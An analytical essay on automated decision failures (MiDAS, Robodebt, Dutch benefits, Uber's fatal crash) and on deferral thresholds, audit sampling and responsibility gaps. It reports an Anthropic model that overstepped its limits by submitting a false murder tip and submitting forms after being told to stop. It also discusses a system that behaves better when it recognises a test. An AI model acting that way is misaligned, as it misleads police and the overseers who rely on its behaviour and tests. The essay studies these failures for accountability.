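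The authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, which made small errors ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost. If a family received €9,000 in benefit and paid only €900 of its own €1,000 share, the authority could demand the whole €9,000 back. It often refused instalment plans to parents it considered deliberately or grossly at fault. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so a parent could win only by showing that the paperwork had been in order.

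The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 over its treatment of more than 200 families whose benefits it had stopped in 2014. An internal legal adviser recommended compensation the same year, but her superiors did not act on this. A parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for answers. By the time a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, the affair had harmed tens of thousands of families, many of them deep in debt.

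The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte led the next one as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so one part of the state in effect paid another.

### Arizona: one operator instead of two

Uber tested its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with two employees in each. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night.

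The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded the record of her movements each time. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

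The operator was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. With it off, the main safeguard against the software's mistakes was a single operator, who had been round the same route 73 times. The car had a camera facing her, but supervisors rarely checked such recordings. Uber knew that operators' attention could lapse, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and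 February 2018.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inconsistent, because the NTSB also explains that people inevitably lose vigilance on such a routine task. He is right about ordinary lapses, but the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch earlier in the trip, which is hard to call a lapse. The NTSB's chairman put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*).

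Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's relatives within weeks of the crash. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's braking system on and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away.

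### Philadelphia: a form that the rules didn't mention

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a message to a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen a person "matching the description" near a certain street. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page about the case contained no description of a suspect.

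An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder during an automated process in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Published accounts mention nobody who approved the submissions, so the human check seems to have been missing from the start. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but a detective who received the tip would still have had to treat it as a witness's statement.

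The police system marked the message as spam and no investigator saw it. That prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to investigate the message's source. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and then stopped the testing process. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police published their own account before the company's report came out and called the delay "unacceptable".

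That report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes several kinds of incident and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". This is fair for the tip, but only because the spam filter stopped it. In another incident, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. Such an instruction works only if the agent recognises the last step, which a technical block on sending anything does not require. Anthropic itself chose the measures it took in response. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

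### How much automation contributed

These cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often organisations fail after reducing human review. Waymo, for example, removed its drivers and had far fewer injuries than human motorists, so a list of failures would leave it out. The evidence also varies in quality. Michigan reviewed its own decisions, and most of what is known about the tip comes from Anthropic.

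Some of the causes had little to do with automation. Michigan's legislature had set the penalty at four times the disputed amount. Dutch officials and judges built and defended the all-or-nothing approach, which would have ruined families even if officials had picked the files by hand. Robodebt was unlawful whether a person or a computer did the averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had expected to explain how such an unreliable method came into use. In the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest".

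If Australian officials had applied the same bad rule themselves, at 20,000 cases a year, they would have needed a year to do the damage that the system could do in a week. Some of them would have phoned an employer or noticed that the same complaint kept coming up. Automation therefore allowed the bad rule to be applied much faster and removed some of the chances for a person to question it. However, having staff on the case was not enough by itself, as Michigan's 44 per cent shows.

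### Why the errors lasted

| Case | How long it ran or went unnoticed | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 22 months | Claimants' lawyers, the state auditor, a congressman |
| Robodebt | More than four years | Recipients, legal centres, tribunal members |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least three years before the Ombudsman's report | Parents and their lawyer, the Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament |
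| Uber | Five months with one operator | Nobody before the crash |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | Anthropic |

In all three benefit schemes, the authority acted on a suspicion and left the claimant to disprove it. Agencies could always do this, but staff once had to work on each file. MiDAS and Robodebt removed almost all of the agency's work in making an accusation, while claimants could still spend hours searching for payslips to answer one. People who had moved, were ill or didn't understand the letter lost by default. The benefits office could avoid this by never treating silence as proof, and by requiring an official to reach the claimant, or at least the employer, before it demands money back.

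Claimants had a legal right of appeal in all three countries. In Michigan most people didn't use it, in Australia the rulings didn't bind the agency in the next case, and in the Netherlands the highest court agreed with the tax authority. An appeal can correct one decision and leave the rule behind it unchanged. Michigan's agency lost 92 per cent of its fraud appeals, which is very strong evidence that its rule was wrong, even though people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The agency could have counted these losses every month, and it would have been reasonable to suspend automatic findings long before the figure got that high.

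The errors were harder for the agencies to notice because they seemed to help the agencies' budgets. False accusations brought in penalties in Michigan and promised savings in Australia, so a rising number of them looked like success. When a claimant repays money they didn't owe, the agency records a recovery, whereas an error that loses the agency money shows up in its accounts as a loss. Someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the recoveries should therefore check a sample of them.

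Anthropic found its own error in 72 days, which is quick compared with four years but slow when an agent can fill in a form in seconds. If the tip had reached a detective in July, the company's discovery in September would have come too late to prevent a wasted search or the questioning of an innocent person.

### Who took the blame

The Uber operator was the only person in the five cases whom a court convicted over the failure itself. She had done something plainly wrong, and a camera had filmed it. The managers who removed her colleague and rarely checked the recordings had made their decisions months earlier, in meetings, and each decision could be defended on its own. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

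In the benefit schemes, there was no one close to the decisions to blame. MiDAS made 40,195 findings without an official's involvement, and the agency moved its director to another job. In the Netherlands, the entire cabinet took political responsibility by resigning, but this didn't establish who had put nationality into the model or ignored the adviser's memo. Australia went furthest in examining individual conduct, but it needed a royal commission with more than 10,000 exhibits to do so, several years after the first debts.

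## Choosing which cases reach a person and how many to audit

The benefits office's remaining official opens only the 50 files a day that the system flags, so the flagging rule determines which errors a person can correct. No rule will flag every error, so the office must also choose how many of the other 950 files to check at random. Probability theory helps with both choices and shows how a rule that looks neutral can leave one group of claimants with most of the uncorrected mistakes.

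### When to escalate

The oldest rule comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned penalties to misreading a character and to rejecting it, and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The machine should therefore reject the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, which is the same as when *p* is below 1 − *c*.

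This *reject rule* applies the same penalty to every rejection, as if the person who took over were equally good at all cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this constant penalty with the person's expected error and called the result *learning to defer*. Their example is a system that looks for skin cancer and is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the system should decide them itself despite its uncertainty.

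Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the combined error is lowest if the machine defers whenever its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They also allow for the cost of asking the expert. Let *h* be the person's chance of error on the case, and *c* the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. The office should then escalate when

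1 − *p* > *h* + *c*.

Suppose officials get 4 per cent of claims wrong and a review costs 1 per cent as much as an error. The right-hand side is then 0.05, so the office should escalate every claim on which the system's confidence is below 95 per cent. If the cost of an error is 1, automating a claim at 90 per cent confidence has an expected cost of 0.10, while sending it to an official has an expected cost of 0.05, including the chance that the official gets it wrong. At 97 per cent, the expected cost of automating the decision is only 0.03, so a review would increase it.

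Higher stakes raise the threshold only slightly. If errors on housing claims do five times as much harm, whether the official or the system makes them, the cost of a review falls to 0.2 per cent of the harm from an error, and the threshold rises to 95.8 per cent. The official's skill matters more. If officials get 12 per cent of claims involving foreign income wrong, the threshold for those claims falls to 87 per cent. If phoning the claimant cuts that error rate to 1 per cent but doubles the cost of the review, the threshold rises to 97 per cent. High stakes therefore justify escalating a claim only if the official is more likely than the system to get it right, or would be with more time.

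Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal and health records with simulated decision-makers. In one test, the simulated person had information that the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the person's decisions about younger defendants. The model learned to pass fewer younger defendants and more older ones to the person. The best combinations of model and person were more accurate than either alone. A real official's weaknesses are harder to learn and can change, as those of Kentucky's judges did after the 2011 law.

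### Errors made with high confidence

The rule works only if *p* is accurate. A system is *calibrated* if it is right in 97 per cent of the cases to which it assigns 97 per cent confidence, and likewise at every other level. Suppose 1,000 claims get a score of 97 per cent. Of these, 900 come from native speakers, and the system gets 882 right. The other 100 come from people who applied in a second language, and it gets 88 right. In total, 970 of the 1,000 decisions are correct, so the system is perfectly calibrated at this level. But it gets 12 per cent of the second-language claims wrong, well above the 5 per cent at which the office wanted a person to look, and no official sees those 12 mistakes because the claims all scored 97 per cent.

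*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports similar patterns in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Models trained on these data tend to learn misleading shortcuts. For example, doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

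When Jones and colleagues let the models abstain from the cases they were least confident about, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group gained less or lost accuracy. In one language task, letting the model skip half the cases raised its accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers for that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones. They picked datasets with known shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the problem is. But an office that looked only at average accuracy would have missed the problem in all five.

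Results were better for models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before they abstained on any cases. Abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. This training requires the developer to know which group each case belongs to, and a benefits office may not record a claimant's first language or disability.

The office could also correct the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. If the office applied this to groups of claimants, it would treat a score of 97 per cent on a second-language claim as 88 per cent, its actual accuracy, and escalate the claim. But the office can do this only once it knows about the 12 per cent error rate, which it won't learn from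 the files the system flags.

Escalating more claims from one group has disadvantages too. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty thresholds in lending can make applicants from groups with little data wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get, while similar applicants from other groups get a quick decision with AI help. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction every time, with a warning if it is uncertain, though they acknowledge that this may not improve decisions. Their solution also needs a person on every case, which the benefits office no longer has.

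Comparing groups' error rates on the cases that no person reviews is a more useful test of fairness than comparing their escalation rates. Escalation rates can differ without being unfair. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a study of software that predicts pupils' answers, abstention rates were between 19 and 22 per cent for every gender category, but they were 15 to 18 per cent for younger pupils and 22 to 29 per cent for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. An office could also escalate 5 per cent of claims from each of two groups and still make far more mistakes on the remaining claims from one of them.

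### When the queue is full

A 95 per cent threshold might flag 120 files on a day when the official has time for 50. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, account for the queue when deciding which cases to escalate. Each new escalation can delay later ones, so the cost of a review depends on how many files are already waiting. If a backlog raises *c* from 1 to 4 per cent, the office should escalate only claims below 92 per cent. This is efficient, but a claim at 93 per cent would go to an official on a quiet day and be decided automatically on a busy one. An office that finds this unacceptable has to employ enough officials for its busiest days or let claimants wait.

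Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback. The office learns the right answer only for claims it escalates. If a few lucky results make the system look reliable at some confidence level, the office stops escalating claims at that level and no longer gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which sends more claims to experts until there is enough evidence. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the experts are always right.

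Reviewers' accuracy depends on what the system sends them. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human accuracy as changing with workload and sets upper and lower limits on how much work a person gets. The lower limit might also help officials keep their skills.

The mix of cases sent to a person can also affect how accurately they judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed on about 10 per cent of all the images, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of the collapsed lungs. That may be sensible, but it means the doctor sees a much higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the full set contains. In a separate experiment, 226 people sorted 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. They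 classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but 62 per cent when nine in ten were. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, so an experienced official may do better. Even so, the office should measure the 4 per cent human error rate on escalated files rather than ordinary claims, because escalated files are usually harder and may nearly all call for the same answer.

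Little research so far considers fairness, deferral and workload together. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that existing medical imaging benchmarks don't test the three in combination.

### What a 1 per cent audit can miss

Official guidance advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override a system, but the override rate covers only cases that someone reviewed. To find mistakes the system made with high confidence, an organisation has to check a random sample of the rest.

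Suppose an agency makes 10,000 automated decisions a month. Group A receives 8,000 of them, with an error rate of 2 per cent, and group B receives 2,000, with an error rate of 5 per cent. A random audit of 1 per cent covers 100 files, of which about 20 come from group B. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. So in more than a third of months, the audit will find no errors in group B, even though its error rate is higher.

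The agency couldn't conclude much from finding one error in group B either, because 20 files from a group with A's error rate would include at least one error about a third of the time. After six months, the chance of having found no errors in group B falls to 0.2 per cent. By then, about 600 people in that group will have received a wrong decision.

The agency can learn more from 100 files by taking 50 from each group. The last row of the table gives the time needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

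| | 80 files from A, 20 from B | 50 files from each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no error in A in a month | 20% | 36% |
| Chance of finding no error in B in a month | 36% | 8% |
| Time to detect the difference | About 23 months | About 12 months |

The agency then has to weight the results by group size when it calculates the overall error rate. The true rate is 2.6 per cent, but an unweighted average over equal samples would give 3.5 per cent. Even with equal samples, a disparity could go undetected for a year, which is a good argument for a larger audit in the first months.

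Disparities are even harder to detect in smaller groups. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, calculates that a test with 8,000 patients per group would detect a five-point gap on its fairness measure 73 per cent of the time. In its benchmark, the median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a group with only a few members may never yield conclusive statistical evidence, however large the disparity.

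The system may still be unfair to such a group even if an audit finds no significant difference. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating the question as unresolved and collecting more data or combining related groups. It also recommends using other evidence, such as which features the system uses and what is known about how the organisation has treated the group. In the benefits office, an official could read every refusal in a group of 30 people, which may reveal the cause of an error even if no statistical test can.

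### The rule of three

Suppose an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct files in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below some limit, the office needs a sample so large that a system at that limit would pass without an error at most 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

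*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An office needs about 300 error-free files (exactly 299) to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 (exactly 2,995) to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives 2,995 as an illustration for software that extracts details such as amounts from documents.

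By the same formula, if all 20 files sampled from group B are correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

A test that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, the chance of 299 correct files in a row is only 22 per cent. An office that finds one error needs 473 files in total to support the same 1 per cent limit. Before it starts, it can fix a larger sample and the number of errors it will accept. It shouldn't keep reading files until the result looks good. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for software that detects AI-written text, notes that an audit whose length depends on its results needs a different, sequential method.

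### Testing before approval ends and after each update

If the benefits office wants a limit of 1 per cent for each of two groups, it needs at least 600 files with reliable answers. At ten minutes each, one official could check them in 100 hours, or less than three weeks. That is a small amount of work for evidence about a system that will make 237,500 decisions a year without a person. The office should check the files while officials still sign every claim, so that they can correct any errors they find before anyone loses money.

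The office can also use the pilot to set the threshold. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts check answers from a pilot, and the method uses their verdicts to test many release rules at once. It picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit, with a stated probability that the limit holds. This is safer than trusting the system's confidence score. But the guarantee covers all released answers together, so the office would have to apply the method to each group separately to protect second-language claimants.

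deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates how much an overall test can hide. Suppose a system fails in 15 per cent of cases in a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and in 2 per cent of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases, meant to show that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, would pass this system 85 per cent of the time. Auditing 1,600 cases would make matters worse, because the system would then pass almost every time. To test the small group properly, an auditor needs 312 cases from it, which means about 31,200 cases if the auditor samples the whole population at random. But if the office knows who belongs to the group, it can draw the 312 directly.

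The office should test how well its reviewers handle escalated cases, not only how well the system handles the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), which assesses AI agents for clinical work, chooses its thresholds using one set of cases and evaluates them on 375 others, but it assumes a success rate for the human reviewers. Experiments on reviewers give little reason to assume a high rate.

A test result applies only to the system tested, which for deVadoss includes the prompts, software tools and memory as well as the model. A change to any of them therefore calls for a new test. An update could leave the average error rate at 2 per cent while moving most of the errors to people with foreign income. The office can run each new version on old claims whose right answers it knows, and officials then need to read only the claims on which the old and new versions disagree. But a supplier who has seen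 the old claims could tune the system to them, so the office still needs a fresh random sample after the update.

Frequent updates also raise the chance that a bad version will pass. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing a version that is only just bad enough that it should fail, and the supplier sends twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of testing in which some versions were borderline. Using the same standard each time let at least one of these through in 23 per cent of the simulated histories. Halving the permitted risk each time cut that to 1 per cent, but approved only 21 per cent of the acceptable versions. These are simulated results, but they suggest that an office might do well to accept fewer, larger updates and test each one thoroughly.

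Testing can also reveal unexpected kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing, based on whether the chance that the next case produces a new kind of failure is below a chosen limit. The basic version assumes that test cases are drawn independently from the same population.

### When the assumptions fail

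The audit formulas also treat each file as independent. But one fault often causes many errors, as when Michigan's agency spread quarterly wages evenly over every week. Suppose 300 clean files come from the employees of only 30 employers, and each employer's files are either all correct or all wrong. The sample then counts as only 30 observations, and the error rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent. The office should spread its sample across employers, districts and weeks, and when it finds an error, it should search for others with the same cause.

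The formulas also work only if the auditor knows the right answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly. If officials notice only half of the system's errors, finding none in 300 files supports an upper limit of 2 per cent on the error rate, not 1 per cent, and they would need about 600 such files to support 1 per cent. Having a second official read each file without seeing the system's answer would help, unless both officials misunderstand the rules in the same way. For predictions such as whether a borrower will default, nobody knows the right answer at the time, and the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

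An audit covers a limited period, so last month's error rate is a poor guide if a factory closes and thousands of people with unusual severance payments apply in one week. The sample also has to represent ordinary decisions, but an AI system that recognises a test may behave better during it. One of deVadoss's calculations assumes a system with a true failure rate of 6 per cent that fails 60 per cent less often on cases it recognises as tests. If it recognised every test case, it would pass an audit with a 5 per cent failure limit 74 per cent of the time. If the auditor secretly selected cases from live decisions, it would pass 0.2 per cent of the time.

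## Who is responsible for a decision no person made

Suppose a lender's system refuses 4,000 loan applications a month, and an audit finds that about 2 per cent of the refusals are wrong. A supervisor watches the totals on a dashboard but never opens an application. About 80 people a month are therefore wrongly refused a loan, and no person at the lender made any of those decisions. One of the 80 is a nurse on parental leave, whose income has dropped for a few months but who has a job to go back to.

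Responsibility for the nurse's refusal can mean several things. *Causal responsibility* covers whatever brought the refusal about, including the system's output and the people who trained and deployed the system. *Blame* requires someone who acted badly enough to deserve resentment or punishment. *Legal liability* determines who must pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. These often go together. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* gives the example of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver causes the injury, deserves the blame, pays compensation and goes to prison. When a machine acts by itself, one kind of responsibility can exist without the others.

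Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lender that publishes its error rate is transparent, but it isn't accountable for that rate until somebody can question the lender and act on the answer. A supervisor who can switch the system off has some control over it, but that control doesn't require anyone to explain or justify their conduct.

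Bovens wrote about public officials, but a regulator can be a lender's forum too. His definition doesn't require the actor to deserve blame. A regulator could make the lender explain why it refused the nurse and reopen the case, even if everyone who worked on the system had acted reasonably.

### Matthias's argument

A *responsibility gap* arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being blamed. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the premise that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who meets these conditions. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because you could not control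 that.

Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Engineers also can't find the fault by reading the program, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and testing is the only way to discover what those numbers do. If the machine learns by trial and error, it has to make some mistakes to improve.

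Matthias thinks supervising the machine is often impossible, because it may have more information than the supervisor or act too fast. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of having the machine, since a rural clinic with a pathologist to check every result would not need a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He concludes that nobody has enough knowledge and control to deserve the blame, and that society is unlikely to give up such machines.

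This argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A lender can keep its model fixed between updates and test the exact version that will make the decisions. Matthias anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a given lift will, so it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". If he was right, the argument also applies to fixed models that have been tested.

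Matthias also mentions two meanings of being responsible but treats them together. One is that a person should be able to explain what they intended and believed. The other is that people may rightly resent, punish or praise them. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving punishment, and several replies to Matthias rely on this distinction.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) used the gap to argue against autonomous weapons. In its example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people, or if it has learned to make choices they didn't foresee, just as parents aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no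 sense unless it can suffer. For Sparrow, a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths, so using such a weapon would be unethical.

Sparrow concedes, however, that if a weapon's autonomy only means that people can't always predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer who gives the order accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose their targets in some stronger sense. A credit model doesn't choose whom to refuse in that sense, so by his own reasoning the lender, like the officer, remains responsible.

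Sparrow also doubts that human approval always settles who is responsible. A fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile makes the final decision but relies on the computer's classification. A loan officer who signs a refusal because of a risk score is in the same position.

Danaher identifies a narrower problem. Lawmakers can provide for compensation by making manufacturers pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. But people who suffer harm also tend to look for someone who deserves punishment, and experiments show that people will punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves. Danaher argues that robots will cause more and more harm without having the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they couldn't have foreseen what the robots would do. He calls the result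 a *retribution gap*.

Danaher accepts that, on a strict view of retribution, nothing has gone wrong here, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He worries that people will find a scapegoat or lose trust in the courts. In reply, *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the wish to punish. Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of choices that are tragic whichever way they go. That may apply to a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, but it doesn't help the lender, whose refusal of the nurse was simply a mistake.

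### Choosing the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander has control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if their order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without the order. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol doesn't control whether it bombs one particular group of soldiers, because it might have found another target or none. But the commander controls whether anyone faces the risk. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies but is clearly responsible.

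Unlike that killer, a commander may mean well. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. Even if taking the risk was right, the leader has to answer for it and perhaps apologise. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on factors such as what evidence they had and whether they were reckless.

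A commander who sends out one mission arguably controls little more than whether the system is switched on, but the lender makes thousands of decisions. It doesn't know that the nurse will be among the 80 people it wrongly refuses next month, but it can be practically certain that it will wrongly refuse some applicants. It can also influence how many by changing the system's threshold or paying for more checks. Matthias was right that such figures can't rule out a particular error, but the lender still has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for the error rate.

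This supports the view that people who choose to deploy a system accept its risks. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object to the word "autonomous" because it hides such choices. If an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, a person gave it permission to do so, and other people designed its training and approved its use. A company can also accept the risk openly, as the maker of the eye-screening system did by taking on liability for the system's diagnoses.

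Danaher considers a stricter version, in which a company's senior managers would answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. A rule known in advance would give managers fair warning and a reason to be careful. But such a rule can punish people for things they didn't know about. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

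Accepting a risk is therefore a good reason to make someone pay for the harm, but a weak reason to punish them unless they were reckless or grossly negligent. A manager who launched the lender's system without ever measuring its errors might have been either. Ignorance would not excuse the manager, who could have ordered an audit.

### When nobody deserves blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes his alternative as a corrective and forward-looking form of responsibility. Under this approach, holding the lender responsible would mostly mean making it put things right and do better. *The Accountability Horizon* also mentions Goetze's idea of moral entanglement, in which people can be responsible for something closely connected to them without being at fault, much as parents apologise for a window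 their child has broken.

Mark Coeckelbergh wants those who develop and use AI to take on duties based on how it could harm the people subjected to it, according to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022). In the nurse's case, the lender can act without finding a culprit. It can explain the refusal, reconsider it, pay for any loss it caused, and look for other applicants whom the system refused because of parental leave.

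Whether this closes the gap depends on what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the debate to an older dispute about the importance of *reactive attitudes* such as resentment. Explanations and repairs close most of the gap if responsibility is mainly about answering for what happened and putting it right, but they leave it open if responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment. The lender owes the nurse an explanation and a correction on either view.

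These duties are easy to neglect if nobody in particular has them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it has little effect. The nurse gets very little help from a lender that "takes full responsibility" but assigns nobody to reopen cases.

### Tracking and tracing

In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a standard for preventing such gaps. The standard, *meaningful human control*, has two conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. *Tracing* means that the system's actions can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible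 for those effects.

The lender refuses loans to people who can't afford the repayments. A few months of parental leave is poor evidence that an applicant can't afford them if the applicant has savings and a job to return to. To test whether the system tracks the lender's reasons, the lender could take 200 old applications that the system approved from people with savings and a job, add a period of parental leave to each and run them again. If the system now refuses 60 of them, it isn't tracking those reasons, however accurate it is on average.

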